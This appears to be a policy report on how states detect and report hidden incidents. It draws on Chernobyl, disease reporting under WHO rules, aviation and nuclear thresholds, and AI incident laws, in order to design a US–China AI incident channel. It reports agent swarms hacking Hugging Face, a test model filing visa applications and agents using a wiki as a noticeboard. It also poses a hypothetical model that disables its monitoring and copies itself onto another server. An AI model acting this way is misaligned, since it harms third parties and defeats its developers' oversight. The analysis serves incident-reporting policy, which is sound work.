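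The best-known case of outsiders discovering an unreported accident is Chernobyl. On the morning of 28 April 1986, radiation monitors at the gate of Sweden's Forsmark nuclear power plant set off an alarm just after employees crossed the open ground between the buildings and the gate. The plant evacuated all the staff it could spare but found no abnormal radiation inside its reactor buildings, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986).

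The institute learned of the alarm at about 10:00. A research centre 200 kilometres down the coast also had abnormal readings, and Finnish and Danish laboratories reported the same. Sweden's defence research institute ran a network of sensitive air samplers it had designed to check whether other countries were observing nuclear test bans. The defence institute heard about Forsmark at 12:15 and analysed a fresh sample from Stockholm. The proportions of radioactive elements pointed to a reactor accident, and the researchers used weather data to trace the air back to the western Soviet Union. By about 13:00 they had a list of five possible sites.

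Chernobyl was on the list of possible sources, but suspicion first fell on the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which was much closer to Sweden, according to Jensen and Lindhe's *Monitoring the fallout*. Radio Moscow announced the Chernobyl accident at 20:00, according to *Accident and immediate consequences*, a chronology by the campaign group WISE. Nearly three days had passed since the explosions, which *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*, by Sweden's geological survey (SGU), dates to the night of 25 to 26 April.

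The timing seems unlikely to be a coincidence, but it does not prove that the Swedish discovery forced the announcement. In the model, p was close to 1 because the evidence drifted across the border and Sweden happened to have the right instruments, though for a different purpose. The Swedes still could not tell from the airborne evidence alone which plant had failed.

### Do governments delay reports of disease?

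Researchers have decades of records on disease outbreaks, compared with the single case of Chernobyl. Much of the cost of reporting an outbreak comes from how other countries react. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours immediately banned its food, and Peru lost far more in food sales and tourism than the epidemic cost it at home.

Governments may also report an outbreak late because they did not know about it. In *Concealing Disease* (2019), the political scientist Catherine Worsnop tried to separate inability to report from unwillingness, using data on how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. She found evidence that unwillingness also delays reports. She concluded that better surveillance is critical but may not be enough unless reporting also does governments less political and economic harm.

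Parties still sometimes report late because they are unable to report sooner. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, field epidemiologists described shortages of staff and diagnostic equipment as well as political and bureaucratic obstacles. A late report on its own is therefore weak evidence of concealment.

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) describes how governments' incentives to report meningitis changed twice. After an outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, but many could not afford the vaccine. Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where the disease was common, which gave African governments a reason not to report it. In 1996 an international group began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that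 could show they had an epidemic, which gave the same governments a reason to report.

The researchers recorded whether each of 54 African countries reported any meningitis cases in each year from 1980 to 2002. Under the Saudi rules, the share of countries reporting fell by an additional 5.0 percentage points a year compared with the earlier trend. Once vaccine was on offer, the share rose by 6.2 points a year. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no similar shifts. When the changes are measured relative to measles reporting, the drop under the Saudi rules shrinks to 3.4 points and becomes statistically weak, while the later rise remains. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that the reward of vaccine encouraged reporting than that the Saudi rules deterred it.

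The drop was also much smaller in the "meningitis belt", 21 countries with a history of outbreaks. Laxminarayan and his co-authors suggest that these countries could not credibly claim to have no cases. The model would predict this, because p is higher when such a claim is less credible. The authors caution that an observational study cannot prove causation, and the World Health Organization introduced a standard reporting method at about the same time as the vaccine scheme. The study measured whether countries reported at all, so it provides little evidence about delay.

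### How WHO can act on rumours

The SARS epidemic showed that an outside body may detect an outbreak and still be unable to warn anyone. *Empowered by Information* (Ge 2025) recounts that in November 2002 a system that scans news media alerted WHO to a possible influenza outbreak in southern China. The Chinese government dismissed WHO's request for information. WHO asked again on 10 February 2003, after Hong Kong media reported an unusual pneumonia. The next day China reported 300 cases and five deaths, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*, and it later acknowledged that the outbreak dated back to 16 November 2002. WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March. The disease reached 29 countries and infected more than 8,000 people.

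At the time, WHO had no authority to publish what it had learned from unofficial sources unless the government concerned confirmed it. Its members changed that in 2005, when they revised the International Health Regulations, an agreement among 196 countries. The current text, including amendments from 2024, is in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). Articles 9 and 10 work in steps:

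1. WHO may consider reports from any source, including news media and doctors. Other countries should, where practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours if they find imported cases or contaminated goods that could spread disease.
2. WHO assesses the report and, before acting on it, asks the country where the outbreak is supposedly happening to verify it. WHO may keep its source confidential only where it can justify doing so.
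3. The country must reply within 24 hours and provide whatever public health information it has.
4. WHO offers to help assess the risk.
5. If the country declines, and the risk is large enough, WHO should share its information with other countries, taking the country's views into account.

Under the 2005 version, WHO "may" share the information at the last step. The 2024 amendments changed "may" to "should" and took effect in September 2025 for most countries that did not reject them. None of this requires WHO to first declare an international emergency, which is a separate power.

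In the model's terms, Article 10 raises p, because a government can no longer keep an outbreak quiet by refusing to confirm it. The Regulations also lower C for governments that notify WHO. Under Article 11, WHO does not make their notifications generally available to other countries until certain conditions arise, such as confirmed international spread, but unofficial reports do not have that protection.

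Ge tested whether the reform changed behaviour by counting the outbreak reports that WHO published on each of 151 countries from 1996 to 2019. Ge expected the largest change in countries politically distant from the United States, as measured by UN General Assembly votes. Such countries could expect harsher border closures and less help after an outbreak, so they had the most reason to hide one. After the reform, reports on these countries increased relative to reports on the others. There was no such relative increase for countries distant from China or Russia.

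The reform lets WHO publish without a government's consent, so the number of published reports could have risen because WHO became more willing to do so. Ge found the same pattern after removing reports that gave no sign of government cooperation, which answers much of this objection. The size of the effect is less certain, because the estimate rises from 0.073 to 0.325 on a logarithmic scale as Ge adds controls and allows each country its own trend over time.

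WHO still depends on governments in practice. Its verification generally requires laboratory confirmation and the consent of national authorities, according to *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*. A country can also answer within 24 hours that it has little information, and WHO has few ways to punish it for doing so.

### Who else would notice an AI incident?

No international body collects unofficial reports of AI incidents and asks governments to verify them. The United States and China could agree to answer each other's questions within a day, as countries must do when WHO asks, but the government asking would first need some evidence of an incident.

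The affected party's own records are the most obvious source of information about an incident. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, in The Straits Times, describes how a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The reporting model assumes that the notifying party knows what happened, but OpenAI could not have told its government about its role until four days after the victim disclosed the attack.

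As in the Chengdu example, a victim's records may not show who or what was responsible. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The department had the applications, but its official said it learned where they came from when Anthropic told it. A foreign ministry in the same position might never receive such a message. The affected party may also hesitate to show its logs to a rival government, since they reveal what it monitors and where its defences are weak.

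Security firms can compare intrusions at many customers, and might notice that the same agent had broken into a hospital in Chengdu and a bank in Singapore. But they would usually have to guess from speed and style whether an AI agent was involved, and their contracts often stop them from naming clients. A firm that sells protection against AI attacks also has a commercial reason to find them, and Beijing and Washington would each have little reason to trust the word of a firm from the other's country.

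A cloud provider knows which customer rented a server and when, information that is missing from the hospital's logs. But it generally does not read what its customers run, and privacy law or its own government may forbid it from sharing what it knows with a foreign state. Some large cloud companies also develop AI models, so the provider may itself have a reason to conceal the incident. If a developer runs its own data centre, no outside provider has these records.

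Employees can see what none of these outsiders can. But an engineer who reported an incident directly to a rival government would risk prosecution, so most would go to their own government or to journalists. How much that achieves depends on the country. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* links press freedom to faster outbreak reporting. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* links civil liberties to the gap between official WHO reports and ProMED-mail, an informal network for sharing outbreak news. If the same holds for AI, China will learn of more unreported American incidents through leaks than the United States will of Chinese ones. An agreement with identical duties for both would then put more pressure to report on Washington than on Beijing.

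### Incidents that never leave the company

Suppose a model under test disables its own monitoring and copies itself to another server inside the developer's network, where engineers find and delete it. No outside victim has logs, and no traffic leaves the network for a security firm to examine. If the developer owns its hardware, only its staff can reveal what happened. Foreign governments may want to know, because their own companies could be training similar models.

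Even the developer's government may not find out. Lee and Hedlin wrote in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* in October 2026 that no US federal law specifically required AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The White House has since called such reporting a national security duty, according to UA.News, which notes that its source specified no sanctions or way to monitor compliance. In China, many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that have no right to inspect developers' internal logs, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian article that makes the same argument. Each company therefore makes its own comparison of C with p × L before its government can. The other country learns of an incident only if both the company and its government decide to report it.

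If outsiders have almost no chance of discovering an incident, an agreement has to put observers inside the company or make reporting cheaper. *Scared to Share*, a study of secrecy in pandemics, favours better protection for sensitive information to encourage governments to share it. That may not be enough here. With a 1% chance of discovery (p) and a $100 million loss if the incident is discovered (L), the government in the example would report only if doing so cost it less than $1 million.

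Under the meningitis scheme, a country that reported an epidemic received vaccine as well as confidentiality. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be for the government that receives the report to say promptly whether its own developers have seen the same behaviour and what stopped it. Both governments would have to share technical knowledge that they now guard from each other, and neither would have much reason to report first if it doubted that it would get a useful answer.

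## Agreed definitions and thresholds in nuclear, health and aviation agreements

Drafters can take away much of the excuse that a vague agreement gives a government caught hiding an incident. They do so by setting a notification threshold, the level of harm, risk or kind of event at which the duty to report begins. Existing agreements offer four ways to write one:

- An effect test asks what the event has done, or might do, to another country.
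- A decision instrument is a fixed set of questions whose answers determine whether officials must report the event.
- A list names the kinds of event that count.
- A severity scale grades each event, and the parties can choose the grade at which reporting starts.

Officials in the notifying country are usually the first to apply an agreement's definitions and thresholds, so a threshold is useful only if honest officials in different countries would apply it the same way.

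### Effects on another country

Governments adopted the IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) five months after Chernobyl. The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which receives the notices and passes them on. Under Article 1, a country has to report an accident that meets four conditions:

1. The accident involves a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor "wherever located", a nuclear fuel plant, a waste site or the transport of nuclear fuel.
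2. Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape.
3. The material has crossed a border or may cross one.
4. The release "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

The listed facilities and activities do not include nuclear weapons. If a warhead broke open in an aircraft crash, the country could report the accident under Article 3 but would not have to.

The fourth condition is the effect test, and the convention does not specify the radiation dose at which a release becomes significant. Chernobyl would have met the test under any interpretation. But suppose a reactor near a border vents a little radioactive gas. The plant's regulator considers the dose harmless, while the neighbouring country has stricter limits for milk and would want to test its dairy farms. Both governments could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the release was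 significant.

A court could probably review this judgment, because the convention does not make it depend on what the reporting country "considers" significant. Under Article 11, either side can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice if consultations fail for a year. But countries can opt out of these procedures, and China, the United States and the Soviet Union all did so when they signed. The United States and China would therefore have to settle any disagreement about a release by negotiation or some other means that both accepted.

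The convention is still an encouraging precedent for AI. Both governments accepted a binding duty to report accidents in a sensitive industry, though they refused to let a tribunal enforce it. China agreed to apply the convention before ratifying it, "in view of the urgency of the question of nuclear safety", according to the IAEA's list of declarations. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) counted 133 parties, four of them international organisations.

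A country has to notify "forthwith", even if it does not yet know why the reactor failed. It then has to promptly supply whatever information it has, including the "assumed or established cause".

It is unclear how often countries have reported accidents under this duty. The convention does not require the IAEA to publish a count of notices. Even a full count would be hard to interpret, because a country can report an accident voluntarily under Article 3 without accepting that it was significant for another country.

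### The questions in Annex 2

The International Health Regulations use a decision instrument, which is in their Annex 2. WHO's current text first sorts events into three groups. A single case of smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza always requires a notice. A second group includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. For these diseases, officials have to work through four questions. They use the same questions for the third group, which is any other event of potential international concern, including one whose cause nobody knows:

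1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the country must notify WHO. Otherwise it does not have to notify yet, but officials should reassess the event when they learn more.

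Eleven smaller questions help officials answer the main four, and a yes to any of them means a yes to the main question it falls under. For example, an event counts as serious if the country needs outside help to investigate it. The answer to the fourth question is yes if foreign officials or international media have asked for more information, so a foreign government can supply one of the two required yes answers by making an enquiry. Under a similar rule for AI incidents, China could supply one of the two for an American incident by asking the US government about it.

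### An outbreak of Lassa fever

In March 2016 a German laboratory confirmed Lassa fever, a viral haemorrhagic fever, in a patient who had been working at a hospital in Togo. Lassa belongs to the second group, so German officials had to use the four questions. They could have reasoned as follows:

1. **Serious impact:** yes. Lassa can be fatal, and Annex 2 treats cases among health staff as a sign of high impact.
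2. **Unusual or unexpected:** probably yes. The virus circulates in West Africa, and Germany rarely sees a case. An official who expected an occasional imported infection might have said no.
3. **International spread:** yes. The infection had already crossed a border, and people in Togo had been in contact with the patient.
4. **Travel or trade restrictions:** probably no, for a single patient.

With two or three positive answers, Germany had to notify WHO. According to *Control measures following a case of imported Lassa fever from Togo*, the laboratory informed WHO headquarters on the night of 9 March, and Germany's national contact point officially reported the case on 10 March. On 13 March, a surgeon who had cared for the patient in Togo tested positive in the United States. Germany reported its second infection on 16 March.

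This was an easy case because a laboratory had identified the virus. Germany's 2011 outbreak of a dangerous E. coli strain would have been harder to judge at the start, since that infection is on neither list. It eventually caused 3,816 cases and 54 deaths, and travellers carried it to 15 other countries, according to *Ten years of weekly epidemiological teleconference (EpiLag)*. By then the answer to at least two of the questions was clearly yes, but an official who had seen only the first few patients with diarrhoea would have had to predict much of this.

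### Time limits and the 2024 amendments

Countries must be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, and must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* describes this as a limit of 72 hours from detection. The 24-hour limit starts only when officials finish the assessment, which gives a government that is reluctant to notify a reason to prolong it.

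The same article shows how much an instrument of this kind can cover. By December 2011, WHO had posted on a secure site 24 events that the United States had reported. Half concerned influenza, but the others included two that a list of diseases would not have covered: an oil spill and the contamination of heparin, a blood-thinning drug.

Sometimes officials know too little to answer the questions. Article 8 used to say that a country "may" keep WHO informed in such cases, and the 2024 amendments changed this to "should". A government can use Article 8 to give provisional notice of an event before anyone has decided whether it is covered, and without conceding that it is. WHO generally keeps these reports confidential under the same rules as formal notifications.

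The amendments also changed Annex 2, which now specifically mentions clusters of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause. Covid-19 first appeared as such a cluster. Officials must work through the four questions for these clusters, but they still do not have to report them automatically. They already had to work through the questions for any event of potential international concern, so the change mainly makes it harder to claim that the questions did not apply. The questions are the same as in the older version of WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*. The new category of "pandemic emergency" concerns what WHO declares later and does not alter the threshold for reporting.

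The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025. Its stated objections concerned sovereignty, civil liberties and Chinese influence over WHO, not the questions in Annex 2, according to Observador's *Estados Unidos rejeitam alterações adotadas pela OMS para combater pandemias* (2025). It left WHO in January 2026, according to Vanguard's *US withdrawal from WHO takes effect one year after Trump’s order* (2026).

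### Do officials reach the same answer?

The best evidence on whether officials apply a threshold consistently comes from Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011). They sent ten invented events to the offices in 193 countries that handle notices to WHO. The 142 offices that replied applied the four questions to each event and said whether it required a notice. Seven outside experts did the same, and the researchers treated an answer as the standard if at least five experts gave it.

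| Events | Offices giving the most common answer, or agreeing with the experts |
|---|---|
| All ten events | Median 78% gave the most common answer |
| Six events that most offices clearly thought required a notice | 76–91% gave that answer |
| The other four events | 54–60% gave the most common answer |
| Five events that the experts would report | 76–91% agreed with the experts |
| Four events that the experts would not report | 42–60% agreed with the experts |

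The experts could not agree on the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people. Most offices thought it required a notice.

Officials were thus fairly good at recognising events that the experts would report, but almost evenly split on those the experts would leave out. They agreed most on obvious points, such as the seriousness of drinking water heavily contaminated with arsenic. They disagreed about how large a rise in dengue cases counts as serious. For a bacterial infection resistant to every available drug, most offices accepted that the event was serious but disagreed about whether it was unusual, because drug resistance is growing everywhere.

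About 64% of offices also broke the two-yes rule at least once, either by deciding against a notice after finding two criteria met or by deciding for one without finding two. Across the nine events to which the rule applied, offices found two or more criteria met in 71% of their answers but thought a notice was required in only 66%. The latter figure fell to 62% when respondents gave their personal opinion. The instrument seems to have made officials somewhat more willing to report, but some still followed their own judgment instead.

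Even the list of diseases did not produce complete agreement. One of the ten events was a case of wild-type polio, which always requires a notice, but at least 9% of offices did not say so. The survey asked offices to go through the four questions for polio too, which may have confused some of them. Training and experience could help, since offices that used Annex 2 more frequently also agreed with the experts more often. But frequency of use and national income together explained only 15% of the variation between offices.

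The study provides little evidence about reluctance to report. The officials did not have to consult a minister or protect a tourism industry, and they may have wanted to appear cautious. The short, invented cases also left out how facts emerge over days in a real outbreak. In some countries, the people who make the final decision may not have taken part. Haustein and colleagues acknowledged that their experts' answers were not universally correct. WHO paid for the study and employed two of the researchers.

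A later study, *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012), tested Annex 2 on 175 past appearances of new, spreading or drug-resistant infections. One investigator applied Annex 2 strictly, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged, with hindsight, which events had turned out to be of international concern.

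| | Of international concern | Not of international concern |
|---|---|---|
| Annex 2 required a notice | 44 | 80 |
| Annex 2 did not require a notice | 2 | 49 |

The instrument missed only two of the 46 important events, but nearly two-thirds of the notices would have been unnecessary. Edelstein and colleagues thought this a reasonable trade-off while countries sent few notices, because a missed epidemic does more harm than a false alarm. They warned that the drawbacks would grow if countries began using Annex 2 more often.

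The investigator's answers matched the experts' later judgment for 96% of events on travel and trade restrictions and 81% on international spread, but only 58% on unusualness and 50% on seriousness. Negotiators can easily accept words such as "serious", but this result suggests that an AI agreement that relied on them would produce many false alarms. The test covered only infections. A single investigator also made all the reporting decisions, so the test cannot show whether different officials would have agreed.

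*Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 133 national offices, in which 95% of those who answered considered the instrument always or usually useful. Half of the offices wanted numerical thresholds for particular diseases. About 40% needed two or three other people or offices to approve a notice before they could send it, which caused delays that better questions would not fix.

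Anema and colleagues also found that many offices lacked information about some of the events they were supposed to assess. Nearly 95% had access to data on new influenza subtypes, but only 29% had access to data on radioactive spills. An AI agreement could have the same problem if it gave the job of assessing incidents to a foreign ministry or treasury that received no reports from AI companies.

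### Accidents and near misses in the air

Aviation relies much more on lists and physical measurements. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the rules in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. For an aircraft with people on board, an event counts as an accident only if it happens between the time the first person boards for a flight and the time everyone has got off. It must also involve a death or serious injury, damage that affects the aircraft's strength or performance and would normally need major repair, or an aircraft that is missing or completely inaccessible.

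Annex 13 then defines "serious injury" to include any broken bone except a simple fracture of a finger, toe or nose, and any hospital stay of more than 48 hours that begins within seven days of the injury. Death or injury from natural causes, or inflicted by another passenger, does not make the event an accident. If two governments disagreed about whether a passenger had broken her wrist, an X-ray would settle it.

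Annex 13 also covers serious incidents, in which circumstances indicate that an accident was highly probable. They differ from accidents only in their result. "Highly probable" is as open to argument as "serious" in the health regulations, so ICAO adds a list of typical examples, including a near collision that required an avoidance manoeuvre, a take-off from a closed or occupied runway, and a cabin fire, even if the crew put it out. The list is guidance and is not exhaustive, but an official who decided that a cabin fire was not a serious incident would have to explain why it was an exception.

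The country where the event happened must notify the other countries concerned, including those where the aircraft was registered and designed. It must not delay the notice because information is missing. It is also responsible for investigating an accident, but may delegate the work to another country. If the event happened over the high seas, the country of registration takes on these duties.

This division of labour suits aviation because the wreckage is usually in the country that has to report and investigate. An intrusion like the one in Chengdu has no obvious location. If an AI agreement gave the duty to "the state of occurrence", as Annex 13 does, the US government could say the incident occurred in China because the hospital is there. The drafters would need to assign the duty to the developer's country or the country where the system ran, and decide what happens when the two are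 different countries.

### Fukushima and the severity scale

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) grades events from 1 to 7. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The country concerned assigns the rating based on harm to people and the environment, loss of control over radioactive material inside the plant, and failure of safety precautions. Governments use INES mainly to explain events to the public, but its history shows what would happen if an agreement used such a scale to trigger reporting.

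After the tsunami of 11 March 2011 disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant, Japan's nuclear regulator changed its rating twice. On 12 March it provisionally put the accident at reactor 1 at level 4. On 18 March it rated the accidents at reactors 1, 2 and 3 at level 5. On 12 April it gave the whole site a provisional rating of level 7, the same as Chernobyl.

The scale's definitions stayed the same during that month, but the regulator had new estimates of how much radioactive material had escaped, most of it in March, and it now rated the plant as a single event. France's nuclear safety authority had already put the accident at level 6 on 15 March, three days before Japan raised its rating to 5. The French estimate was closer to the final rating, but this does not prove that the Japanese regulator was hiding anything, since its staff were trying to assess damaged reactors that nobody could safely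 enter.

If an agreement had required notice only at level 5 or above, Japan could have waited a week after the tsunami and still complied. A severity scale for AI incidents based on victim numbers or repair costs would have the same weakness, because a government often cannot know either figure when a warning would be most useful. The parties could instead require notice when an event might plausibly reach a certain level, but officials would again have to predict how severe it will become, as they do under the nuclear convention.

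### From the meaning of words to the facts

Each of the four forms removes some disagreements and leaves others.

| Form | What it settles in advance | What the parties can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Effect test | Effects on another country are what matters | Whether those effects are likely, and large enough |
| Decision instrument | Which questions to ask, and how many positive answers are enough | The answer to each question |
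| List | Every event of a listed kind is reportable | Whether this event is of that kind, and what to do about an unlisted one |
| Severity scale | The level at which reporting starts | The measurements behind the rating |

With a precise definition, governments don't have to decide whether one case of smallpox is serious enough to report. But they may still disagree about whether the patient has smallpox, and the country that would have to report the case usually controls the test. A government that wants to avoid reporting can delay the test or leave the case unconfirmed. The definition helps even then, because other governments know exactly which test result to ask for.

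Drafters of an agreement on AI incidents should therefore consider who will be able to see the facts on which the threshold depends. If the United States and China agreed to report every case in which an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, they would no longer need to argue about how serious the failure in Chengdu was. But the United States could still decline to report it by saying that nobody had established that an AI agent was involved.

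The agreement could instead start from facts that the hospital can observe. It could require a provisional notice whenever an intrusion from servers in the other country shut down a hospital's systems, even if nobody yet knew whether a person or an AI agent was responsible. China could then show that the threshold had been met before seeing any of the developer's logs. The two governments would have to accept many more notices, most of them probably about ordinary crime.

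## What AI laws count as a reportable incident, and who decides first

Most AI laws passed so far rely on facts that the developer holds, and they let the developer decide first whether those facts amount to an incident. Reporting between governments therefore depends on the developer's decision, because US officials, for example, can tell China only what they know themselves.

### What each law requires

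Article 3(49) of the European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

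Article 73 applies this definition to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The system's provider must report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority, which polices product safety, within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or the breach of rights was widespread. The provider may send an incomplete report first. In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance on these duties, which were meant to give authorities early warning and hold providers accountable, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). But the EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the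 European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. Article 73 will have little practical effect until those rules apply.

Article 55 already applies, and it covers the general-purpose models most likely to cause an international incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes its requirement that providers "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" any serious incident. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports, but a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, allows two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Under the Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company can report before it has settled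 who was at fault.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

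- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

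Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it close to California's law. Its reporting deadline is 72 hours, shorter than California's, and reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a reportable incident much more widely. It would have covered a model acting without a user's request, if the episode gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

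China regulates AI heavily but has no close equivalent to these laws. Lee and Hedlin report that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has recently demanded controls on how models behave, safety tests and safeguards against loss of control. But they conclude that leading AI companies in both China and the United States do not yet provide the information an incident channel would need. The nearest Chinese reporting duty is in the cybersecurity incident measures that took effect in November 2025. These require the operator of an affected network to report incidents above a set threshold within one to four hours, depending on the type of organisation. Reportable incidents include a leak of more than a million people's personal information and a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

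| Law | What triggers a report | Time limit | Recipient | How the authorities can challenge silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most capable models) | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | Binding requests for information, its own evaluation of the model, fines |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National market surveillance authority | Investigations, orders, fines |
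| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Harm to networks or data above a set level | 1 to 4 hours | CAC, a sector regulator or the police | Penalties for late, false or missing reports |

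The Chinese measures are a partial exception to the rule that the developer decides first. If an American company's agent shut down the hospital in Chengdu, the hospital would have to report the failure to the Chinese authorities, though it might not know whether an AI agent caused it.

### The developer's first decision

OpenAI reported one incident to the European Commission in 2026 and did not formally report another. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a noticeboard. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report. The other case was a security incident known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident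 de sécurité* reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had filed no official report. Euractiv noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

On a strict reading of Article 3(49), OpenAI may not have had to report the wiki incident, since nothing published about it describes a death, a lasting disruption or serious damage. It may have reported the incident out of caution, or because it expected the story to come out. Its officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet, according to the Reuters account in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The Commission would not say when it received OpenAI's report, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent it before or after the researchers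 published their findings.

The AI Office can disagree with a company's decision. It can demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, less than a month after it gained these powers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their summer hacking incidents before the public knew, officials said in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The AI Office found the information they had volunteered insufficient and asked for more, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

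These powers work best once the AI Office has heard of an incident. In November the Commission was still asking both companies how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also summarises an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

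Most of the time limits also depend on what the developer knows. The 15 days in Article 73 begin when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a neighbouring law on the security of digital products, requires an early warning within 24 hours. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes Commission guidance that the 24 hours begin only once the manufacturer has made an initial assessment and has "a reasonable degree of certainty". As under the health regulations, a slow assessment delays the deadline, and a company that never looks for incidents may never have to report any. Article 55 partly addresses this for the most capable models by requiring providers to track incidents as well as report them.

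Searching a company's records for incidents can be expensive. OpenAI said in October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for unintended behaviour by its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At that rate, the $15 million annual budget that Lee and Hedlin give for the main US government centre for testing AI would last 30 days. A regulator could more realistically check how the company classified the events it found. *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a practical guide on a site for programmers, advises companies to record why they classified an event as they did, including any dissent. If the law required such notes for events that a company decided not to report, an inspector could at least see that somebody had considered whether to report them.

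### Shared terms from the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has tried to give governments a common vocabulary. Its 2024 definitions distinguish an AI incident, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. The harms resemble those in the EU's definition, but they need not be serious. The OECD has separate terms for more severe events, such as "serious AI incident" and "AI disaster". In 2025 it published a common reporting framework of 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that reports from different countries can be compared.

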